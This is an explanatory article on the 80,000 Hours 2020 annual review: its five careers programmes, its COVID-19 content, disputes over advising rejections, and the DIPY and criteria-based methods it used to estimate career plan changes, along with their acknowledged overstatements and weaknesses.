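# 80,000 Hours' annual review of 2020

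## What is the 2020 review, and what led to it?

80,000 Hours is a London-based nonprofit that researches careers and gives free advice to people who want to do a lot of good through their work. Its name refers to the rough number of hours in a career. In its annual review of 2020, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder and then chief executive, reported what the organisation had done that year, how many careers it believed it had changed, what mistakes it had made and how fast it wanted to grow. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. The organisation's priorities are based largely on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, so it steers people towards working on AI safety and policy, preventing catastrophic pandemics, researching global priorities and building EA itself.

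### The organisation and its money

In an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd traced the organisation to a talk about which careers do the most good, which he gave in Oxford in February 2011 with the philosopher William MacAskill, the other co-founder. Perhaps 20 or 25 people came, and by Todd's count about six later changed careers completely. A small group started work that summer under the name High Impact Careers and switched to the present name in the autumn. 80,000 Hours later made such career changes its basic unit of impact, using the term "plan change" for a change in someone's career that it helped to cause.

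The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as a legal umbrella for 80,000 Hours and its older sister organisation Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. CEA hired its first five staff, including Todd, in 2012. For some years it ran on what it called a "federal" model of five largely autonomous teams. Four of them then merged under one management, while 80,000 Hours stayed separate. CEA's December 2020 post *Giving What We Can and EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* says that 80,000 Hours had its own leadership and made its own decisions, while CEA provided operational support and the two were legally one entity. *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, says that in 2017 the shared operations team was short of staff and financial figures often arrived three to six months late. 80,000 Hours has since become independent.

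Most of the money came from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy in 2020. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists it as having given more than £20 million in total, and no other donor as having given more than £2 million. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended a general-support grant of $3,457,284 for 2020, though *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020), from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gives a lower figure of $2,893,125 and an award date of February 2020. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments, so counts of plan changes can have been at most one factor. Smaller donors in 2020 included the EA Infrastructure Fund and 80,000 Hours' own staff, who gave up part of their salaries.

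### Five programmes

80,000 Hours ran five programmes in 2020: web content, a podcast, a job board, advising and headhunting. The first three reach a large audience cheaply, and the other two help a few people in that audience move into particular roles.

The web content was mainly articles on which problems are most pressing and which careers help to solve them. In 2019 staff had replaced an older career guide with a "key ideas" series as the main introduction, because they thought the guide was too basic for the graduates they most wanted to reach. *EA Organization Updates November 2020* (2020) lists a typical product of that year, a career-planning process with prompts that take readers through the questions to ask and the steps to take. The podcast, hosted mostly by Rob Wiblin, covers the same subjects in more depth, in interviews that often last two or three hours. Its guests in the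 autumn of 2020 included Tristan Harris, who discussed the harms of social media. The job board lists vacancies that staff recommend.

Advising means one-on-one calls in which an adviser helps someone compare options, checks their plan for errors and introduces them to people in the field. Demand far exceeded supply before the pandemic. In 2018, staff advised 217 people while 3,800 signed up to a waiting list, according to 80,000 Hours' review of that year. Headhunting means looking for someone to fill a specific vacancy at an organisation that 80,000 Hours thinks important. By 2020 the two services overlapped so much that Todd merged them into one team under Niel Bowerman. Arden Koehler became head of web, and Wiblin headed the podcast.

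Staff expected each programme to lead people to the others. In the appendix to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours (2019) wrote that people usually read the site for several years, slowly became convinced, and then talked to an adviser or to others in the EA community. Almost none of the most valuable changes had happened without some contact in person. This helps explain the range of programmes, but it also means that several people and groups can usually claim credit for any one success, which made it hard for 80,000 Hours to measure its own share.

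### The document and the goals for 2020

80,000 Hours sent a private version of the review to a couple of its largest donors in November 2020 and released a public version in May 2021, according to a footnote by Todd in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*. For the public version, staff removed confidential information and added fundraising updates and some context for outsiders. They left the substance mostly unchanged, so some of the data and plans were already several months old when Todd (2021) announced the review in *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review*, a post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

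80,000 Hours normally showed its annual review to donors before publishing it. It prepared the 2019 review in November 2019 but waited to publish until some of the largest donors had replied, because it thought everyone else should know the funding situation before being asked for money (80,000 Hours, 2020).

The 2020 review has 42 pages plus appendices, while its predecessor had 109. Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation at the time, gave those figures in the discussion under the next review, which 80,000 Hours (2023) cut to 14 pages. He was explaining that there had been no public review for 2021 because the documents "just take a really long time".

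Todd listed two goals for 2020. The first was to keep all five programmes going and increase the number of plan changes they caused. The second was to add 2.5 full-time equivalents (FTE, where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee), not counting Habiba Islam, who had already accepted a job. The team missed this hiring target, which was moderate for a core team that stood at 14 FTE in December 2020. Todd had kept it moderate to leave time to improve the programmes, settle open questions and preserve the culture.

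### Counting careers in points

Todd reported the year's plan changes in two units created after 80,000 Hours wrote its 2018 review. Until then, the organisation had used a points system called the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC).

80,000 Hours counted a person as a "significant plan change" if they said that 80,000 Hours had led them to shift their career plans and that they expected to do more good as a result. Staff then rated the change by its counterfactual impact, or how much difference 80,000 Hours had made, based on how likely the shift was to have happened anyway and how much more good the person would do in the new path. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) uses ratings of 0.1, 1 and 10. By the end of 2018 the scale was 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with negative ratings for people whose careers had got worse or who had done harm.

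A change rated N earned N points, so two changes rated 10 and one rated 1 earned 21 points in total. The reference point for a rating of 1 was a Giving What We Can pledge by someone with median expected donations, and about a quarter of the changes rated 1 were such pledges. A rating of 10 meant that staff would swap the change for ten of these pledges. The table combines the descriptions and counts that 80,000 Hours published for 2018.

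| Rating | Typical change | New in 2018 | Total, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taking the Giving What We Can pledge, with median expected donations | 487 | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or a junior job at an EA nonprofit | 38 | 133 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or a manager at an EA nonprofit | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | Similar to a change rated 100, with roughly ten times the impact | 0 | 1 |

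The total was very sensitive to a few people. 80,000 Hours had recorded about 6,000 points over its whole history, and 3,000 of them came from the 21 changes in the bottom two rows. If staff misjudged a dozen researchers and managers, the total would be badly off, whereas the same number of mistakes about pledges would hardly change it.

For these top cases, staff followed up the survey by interviewing the person, writing a case study and often asking donors or people in the field how valuable the change was. One published example is Cullen, a law student already interested in EA who was considering corporate, environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a job offer from a research centre in Oxford. Both Cullen and 80,000 Hours thought this path would have been quite unlikely without the advice. Staff also reduced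 the value they gave each change to account for the chance that it would have happened anyway, or only somewhat later. These reductions ranged from 20% or less to 80% or more.

Those discounts largely determine the results, and they are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Even with perfect knowledge, the method can count the same good twice or not at all. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an imaginary person called Sally, who makes a change worth 50 units of good after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups' help, each can truthfully say that the change would not have happened without it, so each claims all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither made a counterfactual difference, so neither gets any credit. 80,000 Hours knew of the problem but had not found a better rule.

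The system had already caused problems in 2017, when the organisation aimed to triple its points but dropped the target halfway through the year. It had paid too little attention to the one to three years needed to produce a change rated 10, and its planned projects were better suited to producing changes rated 1.

### Ajeya Cotra's follow-up

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, found a more serious problem. She contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some of them described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the tracked plan changes by a factor of two.

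80,000 Hours then reviewed its claims and largely agreed, calling the error "the most important mistake we found out about in 2019". It concluded that staff had been too ready to believe they had caused a "trajectory change", a shift in the long-term direction of a career that would not otherwise have occurred. The error was worst for people who already had ties to the EA community, since the community often moves people into such careers without 80,000 Hours' help. Five changes formerly rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard, a large number given that the 2018 review had counted only 21 at that level. The organisation remained unsure how far to revise its estimates, but believed its new standard was close to Cotra's.

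How much a factor of two matters depends on which of the 2018 review's arguments for its cost-effectiveness one found convincing. 80,000 Hours estimated that 100 points had taken about 0.45 years of staff time plus $45,000, and that the median change rated 100 was worth a year or more of work on a top problem, of about the same quality as its own staff's work. Half of that benefit would be little more than the staff time alone. Donors and researchers, however, had typically valued getting someone into such a role several years sooner at $1 million to $3 million in donations, and half of that is still worth far more than the time and money spent. But 80,000 Hours had warned that this second method could overstate its impact, and had told prospective donors to make their own assessments.

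The review of the evidence found other faults, several of which had also made the organisation look better than it should have. One concerned speed-ups, where 80,000 Hours leads someone to make a career change earlier than they otherwise would have. Michael Page, a lawyer who left to work in EA organisations and then in AI policy, estimated that 80,000 Hours had led him to start such work two years earlier. Someone in that position would normally have spent those two years gaining skills and connections, and so would have started better prepared. Staff had not properly subtracted the value of that preparation. They had also been confused about opportunity cost, the value of what they gave up by putting their time and money into 80,000 Hours, which probably made the work seem more cost-effective than it was.

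The case studies were often unclear and sounded more optimistic than intended, and the investigations behind them had not been thorough enough. Ratings were also inconsistent, though at least one known error understated the results. Staff had become stricter about which changes deserved a 10, and thought this had made the 2018 count of such changes about 20% too low. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that many donors had not found the points useful, and that the points had often been of little help in setting internal priorities.

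80,000 Hours decided in 2019 to replace the points, and spent about one FTE that year building two new systems. One examines the few most valuable changes in depth and requires stronger evidence that 80,000 Hours caused them. The other counts a wider range of changes against fixed criteria, and was unfinished at the end of 2019. Todd used both in the 2020 review, and gave the improved evaluation as one reason he now felt ready to prioritise growth over improving the programmes.

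## How did the website, podcast and advising fare in the pandemic year?

80,000 Hours published far more in 2020 than the year before, but its advisers held fewer calls than planned. Todd reported that content grew 64% with 30% more inputs, or about a quarter more content per unit of input (1.64 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.26). He did not define a piece of content in the summary, so a short page of facts about a virus may count as much as a long article on AI policy. Staff also filled some gaps in the key ideas series.

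### The turn to COVID-19

At the start of February 2020, Rob Wiblin recorded a quick podcast episode about the new coronavirus with Howie Lempel, a colleague who had discussed pandemics on the show before joining the staff in 2018. Wiblin (2020), in *Attempted summary of the 2019-nCoV situation*, wrote on the EA Forum that 80,000 Hours had almost never covered topical issues. Doing so could distract the organisation, draw it into secondary subjects or give it a reputation for amateurish commentary. But good news coverage could help new people find the site.

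By mid-March there was little sign of this caution. In *Emergency episode*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) discussed how many people might die of COVID-19 and what individuals and governments could do about it. Staff rushed the recording out on 19 March with more than 60 links and resources. They had also just added a COVID-19 landing page to the site, according to 80,000 Hours' show notes.

*EA Organization Updates*, a monthly round-up of news from EA groups, listed the rest of March's output (Gertler, 2020). It included a guide to the essential facts, advice on fighting the pandemic through work or volunteering, suggestions for donors, and the case for and against trying to suppress the virus. The site also published a list of 200 job vacancies, volunteering opportunities and funding sources. An article collecting good news about COVID-19 became the site's most viral in a few years.

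The effort lasted into April. In the introduction to *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), released on 17 April, Wiblin said the team had "worked overtime" to produce ten pieces. By then, he counted 250 job opportunities and 60 funding sources in the database.

Pandemics were already one of the organisation's priority problems, so covering COVID-19 was less of a departure than it would have been for most careers services. Lewis, who was leading biosecurity research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told listeners that COVID-19 was by now probably "the least neglected topic on the planet", so the chance to have an outsized impact by acting early had gone. He said people without relevant expertise might do more good by carrying on with their existing work. Wiblin presented the episode as a step back towards other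 subjects, since its last third dealt with worse pandemics that might come later. The podcast returned to COVID-19 in episodes such as *Tara Kirk Sell on COVID-19 misinformation, who's done well and badly*, which also covered what to reopen first.

### Remote work

Little is documented about how the staff worked during the pandemic. Wiblin and Lempel recorded the emergency episode "from home isolation". About four weeks later Lempel, still staying in a London flat, interviewed Lewis remotely and apologised in case the sound was worse than usual. Todd does not mention remote work in the review's summary. It is unclear how long staff worked from home, or whether this contributed to the shortfall in advising calls.

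80,000 Hours had some experience of remote work before the pandemic. In its 2022 oral history, Wiblin recalled that Peter Hartree, the lead engineer, worked remotely while Todd wrote much of the career guide on a trip to Thailand with two colleagues. The pandemic did not immediately make 80,000 Hours a remote organisation. When it advertised for an adviser to start in 2022, it wanted someone in London full-time, with up to three months of remote work a year. Under the present, looser policy, described in 80,000 Hours' *Work with us*, staff can agree with their manager to work remotely or from an office in London or Berkeley, depending on the role and on visas.

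### The traffic spike and the career guide

Web traffic grew more than tenfold between 2014 and 2017, to 1.6 million a year, then stalled and did not pass the 2017 level until 2020. Staff later concluded that the pandemic had hidden a weakness, though at the time the increase could have looked like the end of the plateau.

In the discussion under the two-year review that 80,000 Hours published in 2023, Bella, who worked on marketing, said web traffic spiked in early 2020 because 80,000 Hours had material on COVID-19 when many other sites did not, and because people stuck at home were spending more time online. Arden Koehler, the head of web, added that time spent on the career guide had fallen dramatically after staff stopped updating it in 2019 and marked its pages as out of date. The viral article and other pandemic traffic made up for that loss in 2020, but once the extra readers left,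 the site's core articles had fewer regular readers than before.

The time readers spent on the site then fell by 20% in 2021. The drop fits Koehler's account, but the career guide was not the only possible cause. 80,000 Hours also released little new writing in 2021. Wiblin, who had written the two most popular pieces of 2020, moved to the podcast full-time, two other senior people left, and Koehler spent most of the year hiring and building a new team. Older articles also tend to rank lower in search results over time. None of the staff tried to estimate how much each factor contributed.

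Koehler said the team had expected to lose some readers by replacing the guide, but accepted this because it thought the new series would do more good for those who remained. By 2023 Koehler was no longer sure this was right. The 2022 user survey included people who had first found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and had since changed jobs or courses partly because of it. More than a quarter of them named the old guide as an influence, although staff had stopped promoting it at least two years earlier. The team was considering an updated version.

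### The podcast and the job board

Figures for the other two mass-audience programmes in 2020 are scarce. Lempel became the podcast's second solo host, starting with the interview with Lewis. 80,000 Hours later measured growth in listening time against 2020, but its summary gave only the ratio.

One person worked mainly on the job board. Staff had looked through about 20,000 job listings in 2019 and posted the 1,000 most promising, and they planned to post between 1,000 and 3,000 in 2020. The board had more than 500 vacancies, according to the notes for a podcast episode in which Hutchinson, the head of advising, discussed common career questions. This figure counts only vacancies open at one time, so it doesn't show whether staff met the plan for the year. Todd thought each programme was "working on its own terms".

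### What the advisers tried to do

80,000 Hours had expected to advise 200 to 300 people in 2020, compared with about 200 in 2019. Todd reported that it missed its target for calls, but in the summary he did not give the target, the final number or a reason.

More is known about what the calls were for, because Edo Arad, who was trying to estimate the value of career advice from local EA groups, quoted the full document in a comment on Todd's *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* (2021). The one-on-one team wanted to find the most promising new readers who had not yet met anyone from the EA community, and then to "activate" them with one or two calls and some follow-up emails. It analysed recent plan changes and ranked the three things that had helped most:

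1. Introductions to people and jobs.
2. Encouragement, such as telling someone that they had a good plan or that EA had a place for them.
3. Basic checks on the plan, such as adding an option the person had missed or recommending further reading.

The list suggests that a good part of the value came from the team's contacts and reputation, which a written guide cannot easily supply. The ranking is less certain. In the few earlier cases the team had looked at, recommended reading and encouragement stood out, while introductions were less reliable because they depended on whether an adviser happened to know the right person.

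The review also described two other forms that advising could take. An "EA welcoming committee" would speak to more people, with little selection or preparation, and focus on being friendly instead of giving specific advice. "EA mentoring" would take on fewer people and meet each of them many times, until they were fully informed about EA. The existing service was somewhere between the two. It took three to four hours per person in total, and staff could speak to only about a fifth of applicants.

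### Headhunting and the merger

The team had already tried other ways of choosing whom to talk to. Staff sometimes approached people who looked like a good fit for a particular career path. They also tried "role-based" headhunting, working with hiring managers at EA organisations to fill key vacancies. In a 2021 post on the team's plans, Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson said they thought neither had worked as well as talking to people who applied through the website, though they were "fairly uncertain". One advantage was that advisers learned a lot about applicants from their forms before the call, and could choose people the team was able to help.

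80,000 Hours merged advising and headhunting in 2020. By the following year, the merged team of four had stopped searching for candidates for specific vacancies and did not expect to start again soon. It still thought headhunting could be very valuable, and 80,000 Hours planned to relaunch the service in 2023.

In the oral history, Todd went further and said 80,000 Hours had made a mistake by starting headhunting when it did. It had split headhunting off from advising a few years earlier because staff guessed that it might be about twice as effective. Todd now thought an organisation should start a new programme only if it looks perhaps three times better than the existing one, because early estimates are usually too optimistic and leave out the loss of focus. Headhunting also needed a lot of investment before it could reach its potential, and the same effort could have built a much larger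 advising team. Todd was judging with hindsight, and 80,000 Hours couldn't know how it would have done without headhunting, but his view is consistent with what Bowerman and Hutchinson had concluded from their own trials.

### A thousand people a year

After settling on applications, the team wanted to grow. Bowerman and Hutchinson aimed to be speaking with 1,000 people a year in 2023 and to hire at least two more advisers by the end of 2022. At three to four hours per person, speaking with 1,000 people would take 3,000 to 4,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs.

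The advising team was looking for people who were new to EA, read widely, took an interest in longtermism and were excited about using their careers to help others. To find more of them, the team planned to advertise the calls more prominently on the website and to look for outside audiences like that of the blog *Wait But Why*, whose article on choosing a career had already brought in some suitable people. The team also planned to run an experiment every month or two with the length or number of calls per person. Most people had been getting only one call, partly because of the waiting list.

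More publicity would also mean more rejections, which Bowerman and Hutchinson named as one of their biggest worries. One reader argued in the comments that this harm already outweighed the benefits of one-on-one advising, making its overall effect on the world slightly negative. Some applicants waited a month for an answer, and many had applied at an emotional time, having just realised they were unhappy with their work or studies. They found it hard not to take a rejection as meaning "you are not good enough". The reader also thought the team was choosing people who would have done well anyway, citing testimonials from a Cambridge PhD student in machine learning and the president of Harvard Law School's EA group. 80,000 Hours was also so well known as the place to go for career advice that other groups would find it hard to start.

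Another commenter had been "pretty heavy-hearted" after being turned down. One from a lower-middle-class family and a university that was not famous felt that the careers on the website were out of reach and that the message was to look for another club.

Hutchinson accepted much of the complaint about rejection. She called turning people down "unquestionably the worst part of my job", agreed that a month was too long to wait, and said she now reviewed most applications within a week. She explained that a rejection meant only that the team expected to be more useful to someone else, and that staff often lacked the information to judge even that correctly. After another reader suggested saying this on the website, she rewrote the explanation given to rejected applicants. The team also planned to turn each applicant's answers into a document the applicant could share with friends or mentors,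 so the form would be useful even without a call.

Hutchinson disagreed that advisers were picking people who did not need them. Advisers looked for applicants to whom they had "useful things to say", which included introductions and guidance, so the rule should favour people who lacked these. She said the testimonials were misleading because they described people a year or two after their calls. She thought that Cullen, for example, was not yet president of the Harvard group at the time of the call. Her reply answers the examples well, but it does not show how the rejected applicants would have fared with advice. The reader had suggested choosing people by lottery to save time. A lottery among suitable applicants would also have let staff compare those who got a call with those who did not.

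The reader's larger proposal was that two to four experienced staff manage a pool of vetted volunteers. Hutchinson said the team had spent a significant part of the previous year looking for a model that would do as much good with fewer rejections, and had not found one. Arad's comment on the review suggests how much might be lost by using less specialised advisers. He guessed that advice from local groups was 10 to 100 times less effective than a call with 80,000 Hours, mainly because local groups had fewer contacts, needed more time per person and saw less promising applicants. He called this estimate highly uncertain, but still thought giving such advice was a good use of a local group's time.

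As for crowding out other services, Bowerman and Hutchinson had written in their post that people should discuss their careers with many different advisers. They welcomed the coming launch of Probably Good, another careers organisation, and suggested where new projects could apply for funding. A later post, *80k would be happy to see more projects in the careers space*, compares leaving the field to one or two organisations with closing Harvard's physics research because MIT does physics too. Such encouragement probably helps, and Probably Good shows that newcomers could enter, but the reader had complained about the advantage of a famous name, which encouragement does not remove.

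### Growth by 2022

Three of the four remaining programmes were much larger two years after the review. The table shows the growth from 2020 to 2022 that 80,000 Hours reported, and the 2023 totals that Wiblin gave in closing remarks after the oral history, which was released near the end of that year.

| Programme | Measure of growth | 2022 relative to 2020 | Expected total for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
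| One-on-one | Calls | 3 times | More than 1,500 conversations |
| Job board | Clicks on vacancies | 3 times | About 750,000 clicks |
| Podcast | Listening time | 2 times | About 300,000 hours |
| Website | Time spent on the site | 1.1 times | More than 3 million visitors |

The one-on-one team appears to have comfortably passed its goal of 1,000 people, even if some of the 1,500 conversations were second calls with the same person. Its growth from 2020 looks a little stronger than it otherwise would because the team missed its target that year.

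Using 2020 as the baseline has the opposite effect for the website. Time spent on the site fell by 20% in 2021 and rose by 38% in 2022, for a net gain of about 10% over two years (0.80 × 1.38 = 1.10). A reader found this surprisingly small, given that marketing spending had risen from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. Bella replied that most of the money was spent late in the year and was meant to reach new people, who tended to be less interested in the advice than those who found the site on their own. Comparing only the second halves of 2020 and 2022 excludes the early pandemic spike and gives a gain of about 50%. But that comparison also covers the period when the new marketing was strongest, so it is weak evidence of how the site would have done without the extra spending. 80,000 Hours later reported in a job advert that people were spending 6.5 times as many hours on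 its content as before the marketing push began in 2022.

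## How did the review measure impact, and what did it find?

Usage figures are a weak measure of impact, because people can listen to a podcast for years without changing their careers. For the 2020 review, staff used the two systems that had replaced the old points. One covers the few "top plan changes" that staff believed made up most of the total value, and the other covers a much larger group of criteria-based plan changes (CBPCs). Todd reported that in 2020 staff added 12 top plan changes, removed one, and tracked 188 CBPCs.

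### Top plan changes and the DIPY

For each top plan change, staff wrote a case study of what the person had gone on to do and how 80,000 Hours had helped. They often interviewed the person and people who could assess the person's work. They then judged what the person would have done without 80,000 Hours. After Ajeya Cotra's follow-up showed that the organisation was claiming too much, staff stopped taking people at their word when they said 80,000 Hours had changed the direction of their careers. 80,000 Hours was also working on a new case study template with more detailed questions about what else had influenced the person.

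Staff then put a number on the change with a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies a few guesses together. The unit was the discounted, impact-adjusted peak year (DIPY). Edo Arad quoted the review's definition in a comment on Todd's announcement. One DIPY is roughly the value that a promising person produces in one year during the most productive few decades of a career, with later years counting for less. "Promising" here means about as promising as someone who takes an effective altruist approach and now holds a position such as:

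- a postdoc working on a top problem at one of the world's top 30 universities
- one of the 20 most important operations roles in the top problem areas
- a machine learning PhD at a top-three university, with the aim of working on AI safety or policy.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a biologist moves into pandemic prevention, and staff think the new career is worth 10 DIPYs and the old one would have been worth 4, a gain of 6. If they also think there was a 30% chance that the move would not have happened without 80,000 Hours, the organisation can claim 1.8 DIPYs (0.3 × 6). A colleague who puts that chance at 60% would get 3.6 from the same interviews.

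The impact adjustment matters at least as much as the counterfactual. To compare a postdoc in biosecurity with one in AI safety, staff have to decide how much good each kind of work does, and people who have thought about this for years disagree widely. A donor who thinks AI safety research achieves little would value many of these careers at close to zero, and one who thinks some of it speeds up dangerous technology would give some of them a negative value. The DIPY total is therefore mainly useful to people who share most of 80,000 Hours' priorities.

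The impact estimate is also largely a forecast. *Feedback from where?*, a post on the EA Forum, criticised 80,000 Hours for counting calls and plan changes instead of the long-run impact of the people it advises. This is a little unfair, because the case studies do try to value what people achieve. But a PhD student has achieved very little so far, and staff expect nearly all of the value they assign to one to come decades from now.

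### Criteria-based plan changes

The case studies took too long to cover everyone, so 80,000 Hours designed the criteria-based system to take less time per person and include more people. It also wanted the system to show donors more clearly what 80,000 Hours was counting and to get different raters to agree more often.

The clearest published criteria come from the 2022 user survey. Koehler explained that a respondent counted as a CBPC if they had taken a new job or graduate course and reported at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The 2022 survey found 266 CBPCs, but the difference between 188 and 266 can't be read as growth, because the 2020 review may have used different criteria and the 266 came from a single survey.

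The 30% threshold is quite generous, since someone can count as a CBPC while thinking they would probably have made the same move anyway. Counting as one also doesn't depend on how much good the new job does. According to a passage from the survey that a reader quoted under 80,000 Hours' next review, staff who read the 266 responses from 2022 rated 19 as the most impressive for the difference 80,000 Hours had made, and another 69 as moderately impressive. The other two-thirds fell below "moderately impressive".

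To compare CBPCs with top plan changes, staff roughly estimated the impact of a random sample of them. If a sample of 20 averaged half a DIPY (again an invented figure), the 188 CBPCs would be worth about 94 DIPYs. The sample has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to pick the cases they remember, which are likely to be the best ones. But even a random sample can mislead when a few careers matter far more than the rest. A single person worth 20 DIPYs would raise the sample's average by one DIPY and the estimated total by 188. If the sample missed everyone like that, the estimated total would be much too low.

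### What the numbers showed

The 12 new top plan changes were probably worth more than the 188 CBPCs, if staff were right about where most of the value lies. Staff removed the one older case after reviewing it again and deciding it no longer met the criteria.

Staff recorded these changes in 2020, but that year's work probably contributed little to many of them. A marketing employee later said that people took about two years, on average, to go from first hearing of 80,000 Hours to making an important career change. The review therefore gave much better evidence of how well the programmes had worked in 2018 and 2019 than of how well they had worked during the pandemic.

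Todd's best guess at the number of plan changes per FTE in 2018–2019 was 20% lower than he had estimated a year earlier. This corrected an old estimate and does not mean that the programmes got 20% worse in a year. He raised his estimate for 2016–2017, which made the more recent years look worse by comparison. He had also become more confident that 80,000 Hours was useful to the most promising newcomers to longtermist effective altruism. Otherwise his view of cost-effectiveness had changed little, and he expected the ratio to stay about the same or fall moderately as the team grew.

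Brenton Mayer later gave a breakdown by programme for 2018–2019 in the discussion under 80,000 Hours' next review. The estimates came from the analysis done in 2020, and he described them as "not robust".

| Programme | Estimated DIPYs per FTE, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|
| Website | 6.5 |
| Podcast | 4.1 |
| Advising | 3.8 |
| Job board | 2.9 |
| Headhunting | 2.5 |

Arad suggested counting a programme as a success if it yields more than one DIPY per FTE, assuming that an employee of 80,000 Hours would otherwise produce about one DIPY a year by working directly on a top problem. All five programmes meet this standard, and headhunting would still meet it if its true yield were half the estimate. Arad added that some staff might produce more than one DIPY a year in direct work, which would raise the standard.

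The ranking of the programmes is less informative than it looks, because many people use several of them and staff have to decide how to divide the credit. The website's figure is also high partly because articles written in earlier years kept attracting readers without much more staff time.

### Why was 2017 so good?

80,000 Hours did not think it had caused as many plan changes in 2018 or in 2019 as in 2017, even though its budget had grown. Todd called this disappointing. In the passage that Arad quoted from the review under Todd's post, 80,000 Hours offered five guesses at the reason:

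1. People spent six times as many hours on the website in 2017 as in 2015, so it may have reached a new audience that included many people who were easy to help.
2. Peter McIntyre, who did most of the advising in 2017, might be unusually good at it.
3. Advisers encouraged people more forcefully to work on AI safety.
4. Staff wrote the career guide and some of the most popular articles in 2015 and 2016, but these did not attract much traffic until 2017.
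5. The estimates could be wrong.

Todd's leading hypothesis was the first explanation, which fits the website's rapid traffic growth until 2017 and the stall that followed. The fourth explanation fits equally well, though, and would mean that 2017 looked so good partly because much of the work behind its results was done in the previous two years. If either explanation is right, the organisation could not expect to repeat 2017's results just by working as it had then. If McIntyre was the reason, it might have repeated them by finding more advisers like him.

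The third explanation is the most awkward, because 80,000 Hours regretted that it had probably pushed some people too hard. It was also still working out who was suited to AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, several key people in AI safety said in early 2018 that a future researcher should be able to get into one of the top three or so machine learning PhD programmes in the world. 80,000 Hours' career review later said the top ten, though the organisation remained unsure. Some of the people advised in 2017 were by then following older recommendations, but the organisation thought most of them still had good alternatives, such as AI policy or engineering.

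Forceful advice of this kind could raise the DIPY count whether or not it was good. A machine learning PhD aimed at AI safety is one of the careers that define the unit, so persuading someone to start one scores well immediately. If that person turns out to be badly suited to research, the harm may not show up for years. Someone who was put off by the pressure and stopped reading the website would probably never appear in the data.

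The 2016 ratio for advising can mislead because it is based on very little work. The review's table gives 41.5 DIPYs per FTE for that year, more than ten times the figure for 2018–2019, but Arad noticed that it counted only 0.2 FTE of work. The total for 2016 was therefore about 8 DIPYs (41.5 × 0.2 = 8.3), which could come from one or two people. In later years advising took 2.5 to 3 FTE. At 3.8 DIPYs per FTE, that gives roughly 10 or 11 DIPYs a year, not much more than in 2016.

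Either a tenfold increase in staff time achieved very little, or the 2016 figure of 0.2 FTE left out some of the work. The number of calls makes it doubtful that the two periods can be compared directly. About 100 calls on 0.2 FTE in 2016 is 500 per FTE, while about 250 calls on 2.5 to 3 FTE in the later period is 80 to 100 per FTE. Advisers may have prepared less in 2016, but it seems at least as likely that staff with other jobs gave some of the advice and that nobody counted all their hours.

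### Weaknesses of the method

Mayer said the DIPY was the closest he had come to a single measure he could rely on, but that it had "major problems". In the discussion under 80,000 Hours' two-year review, he said that the figures lag by years and take hundreds of hours to compile. They also depend on many judgement calls, so different raters often disagree about the same case, and one person may rate it differently the second time. Todd's 20% revision is therefore hard to interpret, since rating the same careers again could easily produce a change of that size.

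Most of the DIPYs came from case studies in which 80,000 Hours' own staff did the interviews. People who are grateful for free advice may exaggerate how much it helped, especially when talking to the organisation that gave it. One year a third party did the interviews to reduce this problem, but it is unclear whether that was for the 2020 review. The case studies are also confidential, so outsiders can't check whether staff gave 80,000 Hours too much credit. This is a bigger concern than it would be for most charities, because Cotra had already found that error in the 2018 figures.

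Other faults make the total too low. Mayer thought the DIPY captured only a small fraction of the organisation's impact, and staff can't write a case study about someone they have never heard of. A mistake with the newsletter may have made this worse. 80,000 Hours removed the sign-up appeal from its homepage in April 2019 and restored it in November, and sign-ups were about 40% lower in between. People who change careers because of 80,000 Hours are much more likely to fill in its impact survey if they get the newsletter, and appeals on the podcast were much less effective. The 2020 figures may therefore leave out some career changes that they should have included.

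The measure also leaves out side effects, some of them harmful. 80,000 Hours later learned that, in a call before 2019, an adviser had been too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised published work to advance their career and came to regret publishing it, because the work might help others develop dangerous technologies. One such case could outweigh many successful plan changes, and 80,000 Hours is unlikely to find it by searching for the most valuable careers.

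Nobody has worked out the net effect of these errors. The higher figures in the table are large enough to allow for staff having overstated their influence by a factor of two or three, but would not make up for a mistake about which work is valuable.

### Two outside surveys

Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours' main funder, ran its own survey between September and November 2020. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited people who seemed likely to have especially valuable careers, most of whom worked on longtermist problems or were interested in doing so. Up to 217 people answered each question. Open Philanthropy thought the survey had taken a typical respondent about three hours, compared with 20 minutes for the broader EA Survey.

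Open Philanthropy first asked survey respondents which four factors in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do, whether or not these had anything to do with EA. Only about half of the 867 answers clearly related to EA or neighbouring communities. The others included a naturally open mind and a supportive family. This is a useful check on career case studies, since people interviewed about 80,000 Hours wouldn't naturally bring up influences like their family.

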